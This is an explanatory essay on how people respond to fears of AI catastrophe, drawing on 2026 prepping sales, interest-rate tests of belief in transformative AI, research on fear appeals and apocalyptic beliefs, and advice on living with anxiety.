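On 19 November 2026, Walmart said its customers were buying more propane, bottled water and camping gear. A few days earlier, Costco had reported a surge in nervous shoppers buying tinned food and rice, according to The Straits Times' *‘Doomsday prepping’ spikes in US as tech outages drive shopper paranoia* (2026). Tractor Supply, a chain of farm and garden shops, said its sales of emergency goods were growing faster than its other sales for the first time.

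AI was only part of the reason for the rush. Nik Modi, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, traces it to a Pentagon directive about keeping military bases running without outside support, which people on TikTok misread as a sign of a coming 90-day blackout. Governments from Britain to Japan were also running preparedness campaigns, and in November a series of failures hit Outlook, Apple Pay, Chase bank and American airports. Lotz (2026), in *Doomsday prepping goes mainstream*, also attributes the anxiety to outages and threats to infrastructure.

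There is little evidence that a rogue AI caused any of the failures, but AI may have contributed indirectly. The Straits Times describes a growing view that some failures happened because organisations rushed to fix security flaws, which AI tools are finding at a record pace. A shopper who bought a generator because "the computers keep failing" may therefore have been reacting to AI without knowing it.

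Some people name AI as a reason for preparing. KJZZ's *Being a prepper once came with a stigma* (2026) describes Teri Brown, who lives near Denver and worries about the power grid, AI and political unrest. She and her husband began storing extra food before the November outages, along with two 55-gallon water tanks. When full, the tanks would last two people 55 days at the American guideline of a gallon per person per day, far longer than any of the official advice asks for. Brown rarely tells anyone, because she thinks it makes her look like "a tinfoil hat person". If many people feel the same way, surveys will undercount those who prepare.

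The sales reports don't show how many households are involved. If the share of households buying a generator in a given month rose from 0.5 to 1 per cent (invented figures), sales would double and the shelves might empty, but 99 households in 100 would not have bought one that month. The other evidence doesn't show how many households are preparing either. A video maker who teaches prepping estimated that ten times as many people were asking her questions, and another said that army ration packs had doubled in price on Amazon. Modi himself expects only a "modest tailwind" for a few kinds of product.

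Official household surveys, such as those by the American disaster agency FEMA and the European Union's Eurobarometer, are more useful for learning how many homes have supplies than for learning why they have them. To measure the preparedness gap properly, researchers would have to ask the same people what they expect and what they have done about it.

The closest attempt to measure the gap between what people expect and what they do is a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, which runs from May 2025 to April 2028. ORI's *The End of the World* says researchers will ask nationally representative samples how they see global catastrophes, including those caused by AI, and whether they intend to protect themselves or look for information. ORI calls it the first systematic study of its kind. But people who intend to buy a water filter often don't, so even this project may not show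 how large the gap is.

### Interest rates as a test of belief

Asking people about their beliefs is cheap, and so is answering. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore look at what people do with their money. Their test uses the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. In a simplified form, with extinction as a separate term, the rate is:

r = ρ + h + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much people prefer having things now), h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how much people dislike consuming a lot in some years and little in others.

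The risk of extinction raises interest rates because lenders may not be around to collect. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that everyone dies, lenders will want about 5 percentage points more interest. Expected growth also raises rates, because people who expect to be much richer in ten years would rather borrow and spend some of that wealth now, and few of them want to lend.

With ρ at 1 per cent, γ at 1 and growth at 2 per cent, the real interest rate is 3 per cent. Adding a 5 per cent yearly risk of extinction raises it to 8 per cent. If AI instead raised growth to 20 per cent with no risk of extinction, the rate would be 21 per cent. Either prospect should therefore push interest rates up, even if investors disagree about which is coming.

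Actual rates were far below this. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022 and had been below zero that March. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at minus 2.4 per cent. Real rates never rose above 5 per cent in the data Chow and colleagues use. They conclude that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years, and that either it is unlikely for several decades or markets are badly wrong.

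These rates are now old. They date from before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so they can't show what investors believe in late 2026. Whatever the rate is today, though, anyone can repeat the test by comparing it with the formula. The following table does this for several levels of worry, keeping growth at 2 per cent:

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Yearly chance | Real rate from the formula |
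|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 0.35% | 3.4% |
| 26% | 1% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| 79% | 5% | 8.0% |

A 5 per cent yearly risk of extinction amounts to a 79 per cent chance within 30 years. Someone with a more ordinary level of worry, such as a 10 per cent chance over the same period, should want only about a third of a percentage point more interest, which would be very hard to detect. The formula gives 3 per cent for a world without any AI, but the actual rate in 2022 was 1.6 per cent. That 1.4-point error is as large as the effect of a one in three chance of extinction within 30 years. The test can therefore rule out that investors were nearly certain of extinction or explosive growth, but not that they were fairly worried.

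The evidence from interest rates also covers only people who lend and borrow a lot. Investors affect rates roughly in proportion to their wealth, so if a third of the population feared extinction but owned few bonds, rates would barely change. Pension funds buy long-term bonds to match the pensions they have promised, whatever their managers think about AI.

### Do people who expect to die save less?

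Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on how existential risk affects interest rates, but there is some on how individuals respond to the risk of death. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy, and people who could get it saved more and spent more on education. In another study there, people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. In a third study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

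The farming study is the most relevant, because the researchers changed only what people believed. All three studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. The fear of extinction might reduce saving even more, because a farmer who expects to die early can still leave cattle to her children, while extinction leaves no heirs. On the other hand, someone worried about AI has conflicting forecasts rather than a definite diagnosis like that of a person with the Huntington's gene.

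The fear of nuclear war is a closer comparison. According to Chow and colleagues, research by the economist Joel Slemrod and others found that during the Cold War, people who thought a nuclear war was more likely saved less. Another paper found that during the Cuban missile crisis, shares in companies headquartered in cities that Soviet missiles were likely to hit did worse than others.

A nuclear war would leave many survivors who could use their savings. If people who feared such a war saved less, they may have assumed that they or their money wouldn't survive it. They may also have differed from other people in other ways. For example, someone who is pessimistic about everything might both expect a war and see no point in saving. Chow and colleagues say the available studies have severe limitations for their purpose, and the result seems too weak to predict what people who fear AI will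 do.

### Reasons to save more

People who expect a disaster that they will survive should usually save more as a precaution, and Chow and colleagues accept that such disasters probably lower interest rates. This matters for the preparedness gap because the disasters that Norman calls the messy middle are survivable. Real interest rates could therefore be low even if investors expected years of blackouts and unemployment, but not extinction.

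Decker, in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, raises a different objection. Growth can let people buy things that don't exist yet, as well as more of what they already have. A person of 60 with a failing heart might give up a new car today if the same money could buy a working artificial heart in 2036. If AI makes future money more useful in this way, people will want to save more, and interest rates might fall as AI approaches. The argument works best for people who can't get much more out of spending today, and it doesn't extend to a family that has trouble paying the rent.

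People might also save to secure a share of the AI economy. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models what happens if AI takes over all work and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. In his main case, each household's share of this AI labour is proportional to its wealth when transformative AI arrives. He takes the likely arrival dates from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus.

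| Maresca's model, first year | One-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's dates, no competition | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra's dates, with competition | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus dates, no competition | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus dates, with competition | 16.34% | 12.47% |

In this model, interest rates rise even though people save more, which would normally make loans cheaper. Households can save by owning capital, such as shares in factories, or by lending money by buying bonds. Only capital counts towards their share of AI labour, so nobody will lend unless bonds pay a lot of interest to make up for it. Meanwhile the ordinary return on capital falls, because everyone is buying it.

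This saving doesn't give any household a larger share, because every household in the model is the same and they all save equally. They would be better off if they could agree to save less, but each one would then have a reason to break the agreement.

The model's predictions are too extreme to take literally. Households start by saving about 80 per cent of economic output, which Maresca admits is unrealistic. The model also assumes that everyone shares the forecasters' beliefs, that growth jumps to 30 per cent a year, and that nobody dies. Without the competition, households save less than usual and at first use up some of their capital, because they expect to be rich later. Belief in transformative AI can therefore raise or lower saving, depending on how households expect the gains to be shared out.

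| What someone expects from AI | Saving | Real interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Less | Higher |
| Great wealth for everyone | Less | Higher |
| A disaster that they survive | More | Lower |
| Much better things to buy later | More | Lower |
| Wealth mainly for those who already own capital | More | Higher, in Maresca's model |

This is why Nate Soares and Haroon Choudery can both expect AI to change everything and do opposite things with their money. It also means nobody can tell from a person's savings alone whether they take AI seriously.

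### How bonds reacted to new AI models

Changes in interest rates may be more useful than their level, since an error in the formula matters less if it stays the same from week to week. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, compared yields on US government bonds 15 trading days before and 15 trading days after each of 15 major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024.

Yields on long-term bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around the release of new models. They should have risen if the releases made investors expect doom or rapid growth sooner. To test whether the fall could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. For 30-year bonds, random dates gave a change at least as large only about 2.5 per cent of the time. Comparing yields five days before and after a release gives a less convincing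 figure of about 12 per cent.

In their simple model, yields fall when investors expect less growth or think an extreme outcome has become less likely. The model can't distinguish between two extreme outcomes, "doom" (extinction) and "bliss" (so much wealth that nothing is scarce), because savings are useless in both. If the whole change came from beliefs about doom or bliss, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly probability of doom or bliss by 0.132 percentage points. If it came from beliefs about growth, and γ is 1, the average release lowered expected growth by the same amount.

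These numbers seem too large. Over 15 releases they add up to about 2 percentage points. Unless other news pushed beliefs back up in between, investors must either have started with at least a 2 per cent yearly chance of doom or bliss (about 45 per cent over 30 years) or have stopped expecting nearly all of the economy's normal growth. Both are hard to believe of investors who had accepted a real return of 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022.

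So something else probably explains at least part of the fall in yields. Andrews and Farboodi mention that investors might have become less afraid of an American default because they expected AI to raise tax revenue, but yields on company bonds fell by about as much, which counts against this. People may also have saved more because they were worried about their own jobs. The model has a single representative investor, so it can't represent a worker's fear of losing a salary to somebody else. Job worries would fit Norman's messy middle better than doom or bliss, but we can't tell from the bond data whether they contributed to the fall.

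The finding is still evidence against the idea that investors ignore AI, but it isn't evidence that they were preparing for the end of the world. The price of one of the world's most heavily traded assets moved around these dates, and the timing is unlikely to be chance.

### Why is there a gap?

Perhaps people don't believe what they tell pollsters. Seventeen per cent of American adults is roughly 45 million people, and if most of those with pensions had emptied them, the withdrawals would have been noticeable. Some respondents probably chose "almost certainly" to show that they dislike AI companies or want the government to act. This explanation is most convincing for the most extreme answers, which should lead to the largest changes in behaviour. It is less convincing for the larger number of people who are only somewhat concerned, because their beliefs may not call for much change.

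A simple calculation shows how little. Suppose someone has £1.5 million to spend over the next 50 years, or £30,000 a year, counting future earnings. There is a 10 per cent chance that the world ends in ten years, and otherwise nothing changes. With γ at 1, and ignoring impatience and interest, the best plan is to multiply spending after the ten years by the chance of still being alive:

later spending = 0.9 × earlier spending

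This means spending about £32,600 a year for ten years and £29,300 a year after that. To this person, the new plan is worth about £28 a year more than ignoring the threat. A saver who would lose tax relief or an employer's contribution by changing plans would be better off leaving the pension unchanged. With a 50 per cent chance of doom, the best plan is to spend £50,000 a year and then £25,000, and the gain is worth about £1,500 a year. That gain is worth having, but the person still saves for the 50 per cent chance that doom doesn't come.

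People may also fail to prepare because they see nothing useful to do. Stored food doesn't help against extinction, so a person can sincerely fear it and still buy nothing. Shopping in autumn 2026 fits this explanation quite well. Warnings that AI might kill everyone filled the news in September, but shops reported the rush in November, when the immediate fear was a loss of power and payments, which water and a generator can help people get through. The timing is weak evidence, though, because the blackout rumour began in late September and Tractor Supply had seen rising sales throughout the year.

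People who can't protect themselves can still ask others to do it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down rather than stop it. If the danger is extinction, supporting regulation is a more sensible response than buying tinned food, but a survey that counted only supplies would record these people as doing nothing. However, telling a pollster that you support a rule takes no more effort than saying you are afraid.

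Chow and colleagues allow that markets might be wrong. They estimate that in that case investors could make at least $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone by betting that rates will rise, because bond prices fall when rates rise. If the real rate on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end went from 1.6 to 3.6 per cent, its price would drop by about 44 per cent.

Normally traders would exploit such a large opportunity until the error disappeared. But nobody could spend the winnings from a bet on extinction after it happened. The bet pays only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to enjoy the money, so someone who expects a sudden end has little reason to make it. Market prices could therefore understate the risk of extinction for a long time. This explanation is weaker for rapid growth, because the traders would still be alive, though already so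 rich that the extra money would mean less to them.

For most households, mild beliefs and a lack of useful options explain the gap between what people say they expect and what they do better than insincerity does. The evidence from 2022 is good evidence that investors did not widely expect imminent doom or explosive growth, but it is poor evidence against nearly any other expectation, including the survivable disasters for which people store food. Researchers could settle much of the question about households by asking people how likely they think a specific disaster is, such as a month without power by 2030, and then checking what supplies they have at home.

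## How does the mind deal with worst cases?

People are more likely to act on a fear if they know of something that would help and think they can do it. Otherwise, they may avoid the subject, play down the danger or dismiss whoever raised it. Even before that, they may have misjudged the threat. A detailed story can make a disaster seem more likely than it is, and people can underestimate how serious a disaster would be if it is enormous or unfamiliar.

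### Four questions about a threat

Protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975, describes how people decide whether to protect themselves. They consider four questions:

1. How bad would it be?
2. How likely is it to happen to me?
3. Would anything help?
4. Could I do it?

*When information security depends on font size*, a study of computer warnings, explains that under this theory, a threat must outweigh whatever people like about carrying on as usual before they act. Their confidence in the remedy and in their ability to use it must then outweigh its drawbacks.

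Criminals who use AI to imitate a woman's voice could trick her parents into sending them thousands of pounds. A family password would help and takes five minutes to agree on, so the theory predicts that many families would choose one if someone suggested it. An AI takeover that killed everyone would be incomparably worse, but a household can't buy anything that would stop it. The greater threat could therefore lead to less action, even from someone who took both seriously. Two weeks without power falls somewhere in between, because stored water would clearly help but someone in a small flat may have nowhere to put it.

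*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that people are much more confident in society's ability to reduce the risk of extinction than in their own. In one of its surveys, 92 per cent of 185 Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. In another, 251 Americans rated how much different groups could do, on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments averaged 5.8 and typical citizens 3.0. Someone with these views might well leave the problem to the government.

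According to a later theory, the extended parallel process model, people who are very afraid but see no good response stop trying to control the danger and try to control their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, minimise the threat or reject the message, according to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*. For example, someone who reads that AI could kill everyone by 2030 might stop reading about AI, or decide that the writer only wants attention. *Appeal to fear in health care* credits Janis and Feshbach with describing such reactions as early as 1953: inattention, hostility towards the speaker and "defensive avoidance".

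### Does frightening people backfire?

Psychologists have tested these ideas with fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger to get people to act. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) combined 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants in total. On average, frightening messages moved people's intentions and behaviour 0.31 standard deviations in the recommended direction. At that size, a random person who saw the frightening message would score higher than a random person who saw a milder one, or none, about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect.

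The effect was 0.35 when the message said that the recommended action works, and 0.18 when it didn't. Telling people that they could carry out the action made no clear difference. So the third question, whether the action works, may matter more than the fourth, whether people can do it, although studies rarely vary the two separately.

Messages that offered no such reassurance still had a small positive effect on average, which is evidence against the idea that fear without a remedy usually backfires. *Threatening communication*, a stricter review by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, is less encouraging. It included only six experiments, the ones that varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it and measured what people did. According to *Reactions to threatening health messages*, the review found that threats changed behaviour only when people had an effective response they could carry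 out. When they didn't, the effect was negative and almost statistically significant.

Six experiments are too few to settle this, and not every study supports the theory. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* found that adding coping advice did not significantly increase people's intention to change, though the study may have been too small to detect the effect. Frightening messages seem to work better with advice on how to cope, but it isn't clear how often they backfire without it.

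Warnings about AI may have less effect than the average message in Bigsby and Albarracín's review, where about 80 per cent of the messages concerned health. People who aren't told whether an action works fall back on what they already believe, and most probably already believe that vaccines and condoms work. They are unlikely to believe the same about attempts to stop a superintelligence. For messages about the environment or society, which are closer to AI risk than smoking is, the average effect was only 0.06.

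### Who expects the end of the world?

Many people have beliefs about the end of the world that are older than any worry about AI. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, developed a questionnaire about these beliefs in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. They then surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. The questionnaire measures five things:

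- how soon people think the end will come
- whether humans will cause it
- whether God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence people feel they have over it
- whether they think it will be good or bad.

In the American survey, 28.9 per cent of respondents agreed that the world would end in their lifetime (Felton, 2026, *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*). Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean the end of humanity, while others mean the collapse of civilisation, its transformation into a utopia, or the destruction of the Earth by something like a comet. These different meanings may partly explain why so many people expect "the end" while the median American in Coleman and colleagues' surveys puts the chance of human extinction this century at only 5 per cent.

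Belief in the end generally declined with age, except among evangelicals and Muslims. The wording of the question could explain part of the decline, because "in your lifetime" covers more years for a young person. If two people both think the end has a 0.5 per cent chance of coming each year, one with 60 years to live should expect a 26 per cent chance of seeing it, and one with 15 years a 7 per cent chance.

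The researchers then asked each participant about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random. The technological kind included AI. Participants said how serious the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. The extreme actions were spending 10 per cent of national income on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

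| People who believed that | Compared with others, they |
|---|---|
| The end is near | Saw the risks as more serious and supported extreme action more |
| Humans will cause it | Saw the risks as more serious and supported extreme action more |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Supported extreme action less |
| It will be good | Tolerated more risk, but also supported extreme action more |

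The last result puzzled the researchers, according to *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026). It remained after they accounted for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. One possible explanation is that the measure includes overthrowing the government, which may appeal to people who already want the present order to end.

All of these results are correlations. The researchers could randomly assign the risk each person considered, but not the person's beliefs. Some other trait might make people both expect the end and want drastic measures, or existing worry about nuclear war might lead people to conclude that the end is near. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) also reports that the beliefs accounted for only about 15 per cent of the differences in how serious people thought the risks were.

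In the survey, people who expected the end wanted more done about it. This is still useful evidence against a simple view of the preparedness gap, in which such people give up on the future. It also seems to conflict with Billet's claim in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. Both could be true, since ticking a box in favour of drastic government action requires little motivation. Studies of religion and climate attitudes don't settle the question either. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence on end-times belief as mixed.

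Some people who predict the end may not really believe it. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one person in seven worldwide said the end was near, and 8 per cent named that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few of them seem to have lost sleep over it or taken out loans they didn't expect to repay. The essay concludes that they didn't really believe it, and suggests that some people may enjoy such predictions more than they fear them. That conclusion is reasonable for people who named a date seven months away, but much weaker for someone who thinks AI may cause a disaster sometime in the next fifty years, because that person has much less reason to live differently today.

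### Why a detailed disaster seems likely

Every detail added to a prediction makes it less likely to come true, or at best leaves its probability unchanged. But details help people imagine the event and see how one thing could lead to another, so a more detailed prediction can seem more likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

*Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an experiment on how people judge the likelihood of bad outcomes. In the early 1980s, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave a higher probability, although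 its prediction could come true only if the first group's did too.

Here is a similar story about AI. Criminals use an AI model to break into a software company. The attack stops card payments across Europe, and they stay down for two weeks. Riots break out, and soldiers have to guard the food depots. Suppose that the break-in has a 30 per cent chance of happening in the next few years, and that the later steps have chances of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. (These figures are invented.) The chance of the whole story is:

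0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0018

The whole story has a 0.18 per cent chance of happening, or about 1 in 550. The soldiers make it much easier to picture, but without the last step its chance would be 0.6 per cent, more than three times as high.

People can also make the opposite mistake. Someone might give the riots a 1 per cent chance, rather than 20, because Europe is calm today, forgetting that in the scenario nobody has been able to buy food with a card for two weeks. Their estimate for the whole scenario would then be twenty times lower. Anyone who breaks a scenario into enough steps and is a little too doubtful about each one can make almost anything look impossible.

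Disaster in general can also be much more likely than any one story about it. If there were 100 independent ways for society to break down, each with a 0.18 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would happen would be about 16 per cent. A household that stores water doesn't have to guess which one it will be. Although a film about soldiers at a food depot is a poor reason to expect that particular disaster, storing water can still make sense however far-fetched the film is.

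### Why a huge disaster seems small

People's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, which is called scope neglect. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people said how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People probably imagined one exhausted bird covered in oil, so the number made little difference to how they felt.

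Coleman and colleagues found something similar with human deaths. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20 per cent. When participants first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people, the median fell to 9.5 per cent. The comparison apparently helped them notice how much worse extinction would be.

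Even the lower figure is high if only expected deaths matter. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so by that measure someone who would put the city first at a 10 per cent risk should put the world first at a risk of about 1 in 80,000.

The change in people's answers didn't affect their priorities. Both groups gave extinction about the same weight when they divided limited resources between preventing it and causes such as healthcare and education. Other participants took a 10 to 15 minute lesson in multiplying probabilities by consequences, which lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent but didn't change their priorities either. Perhaps people already know what they want governments to do about hospitals and schools, and a short exercise about probabilities isn't enough to change that.

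In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a version of Parfit's comparison to test whether people take into account the future that extinction would destroy. They asked participants to consider no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two.

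| Who answered, and what they read | Share who thought the last 20 per cent made the greater difference |
|---|---|
| British public, no prompt | 23% |
| American public, no prompt | 19% |
| British public, told to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| British public, told that survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future | 77% |
| People whose main cause is reducing existential risk, no prompt | 86% |

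The share roughly doubled when the researchers reminded people of the long term, probably because many of them hadn't thought about it. It also rose to 44 per cent when the victims were zebras. The researchers think people feel so strongly for human victims that they concentrate on the deaths and forget the future.

Half the British public still disagreed with Parfit after the reminder, but that isn't necessarily a mistake, since they may care mainly about people now alive. Scope neglect is more clearly a mistake with the birds, because few people would defend the view that 200,000 birds matter about as much as 2,000.

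People also tend to assume that tomorrow will be like today, sometimes even when a disaster has already begun. Psychologists call this normalcy bias. Yudkowsky gives the example of people near rivers who treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. Dams make small floods rarer, so people feel safe and build on the flood plain, and the rare large flood then does more damage. Something similar could happen with AI if companies contain one incident after another and everyone concludes that they will contain the next.

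People assume that life will continue as normal because that assumption is usually right. Most predicted catastrophes don't happen, and someone who prepared for all of them would have little time for anything else. The assumption is least reliable for new technology, because there are few similar past cases.

### What are preppers like?

*On Post-apocalyptic and Doomsday Prepping Beliefs* (Fetterman et al., 2019) reports seven studies with about 1,000 participants. In questionnaires, people who expected a collapse and thought they should prepare for it tended to be less agreeable and less humble, and more cynical, paranoid, conservative and inclined to believe in conspiracies. They felt a stronger need to prepare when they had bad experiences in their daily lives.

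Most of these participants were not preppers, although the last two studies compared preppers with other people. Some of the correlations are unsurprising, because anyone who thinks strangers will turn violent in a disaster has more reason to stock up, whether or not the cynicism came before the prepping. That belief is mostly wrong about ordinary disasters, in which survivors usually help each other.

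*Doomsday Prepping During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) surveyed 384 people online, using the same questionnaire and a new one about preparing for Covid. Men and people closer to the virus prepared more. If being near an outbreak led people to store more, then prepping depends on circumstances as well as personality, and many people who would never call themselves preppers will prepare when the danger seems close.

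Interviews give a different impression. For *Preparing for the unknown... unknowns* (2018), the sociologist Michael Mills spent time with 39 American preppers. Most of them worried about a range of disasters they had heard about in the news, rather than one particular apocalypse, and had gone further than most people in following the government's advice to store supplies. Teri Brown, with her water tanks near Denver, seems similar to them.

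Both kinds of research have weaknesses. Preppers who agree to talk to an academic may be more open and trusting than those who refuse, and they have an obvious reason to appear sensible. A questionnaire may pick up cynicism in people who have done no more to prepare than own a torch. The two findings are also compatible, since a large group can lean slightly towards suspicion even if most of its members are ordinary, cautious people. Neither finding gives much reason to think there is anything wrong with someone who stores two weeks of food because of AI.

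### Living with the fear

It is hard to say how many people are seriously distressed about AI. The polls of autumn 2026 show widespread concern, but someone can be very concerned without being distressed. Most of what is known about researchers comes from what they choose to say in public, and some have resigned with frightening warnings. Some people do seem to need help, since members of the internet forum LessWrong have compiled a guide, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, for those who find the subject hard to bear.

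Researchers who work on AI risk can do something about it, which should protect them from the helplessness that leads to avoidance. But they have to think about the danger all day. And if they are like the people in the last row of the table above, they consider extinction much worse than most people do.

More is known about distress over climate change than about distress over AI. Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-nine per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45 per cent said their feelings about it affected their daily lives. These figures can't be assumed to apply to AI, because many young people have already lived through heatwaves or floods but have mostly just read about disasters caused by AI.

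One common piece of advice is to read less news. The best-known evidence comes from a study of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, in which people who spent six or more hours a day on coverage in the week after the attack reported more acute stress than people who had been at the scene. The coverage may not have caused the stress, since anxious people may watch more. But following the advice has little downside, because someone who checks the news once a day will probably still hear about anything that requires them to act.

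Another piece of advice is to do something useful. This fits protection motivation theory, but following it may not make people feel better. The Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala (2012) studied how 12-year-olds coped with climate change. Those who concentrated on solving the problem did more for the environment but also felt worse in everyday life, perhaps because one child can't solve it. Children who also found meaning or reasons for hope seemed partly protected from this. So people who take up AI safety work mainly to feel calmer may be disappointed.

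In a 2022 essay on "death with dignity", Yudkowsky suggested a way to make such work bearable for people who expect it to fail. They could stop judging themselves by whether humanity survives and aim instead to improve its chances, however slightly. This gives them a goal they can reach, which should help, according to the theory. But he also told readers that humanity was almost certain to fail, and some of them may have found that harder to live with than their original fear.

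People who expect something good after the end may find it easier to live with the threat, though nobody can adopt such a belief just for comfort. Billet told DW that people can tolerate dangers that distress others if they believe that they have a role to play and that a utopia will follow. *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016) found in two studies that people who firmly believed in an immortal soul showed less resistance to an article predicting the end of humanity.

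For someone whose worry takes up hours of the day or keeps them from working, cognitive behavioural therapy has much better evidence behind it. Many trials have found that it helps people with anxiety disorders, though they weren't about fear of AI. A therapist can't promise that the danger isn't real, but a patient can learn to notice when they are going over the same thoughts without getting anywhere, even if the forecast is right. The advice to go on living a normal life is based on argument rather than trials, but it is similar to what therapists recommend to people whose fears have made them give up things they enjoy.
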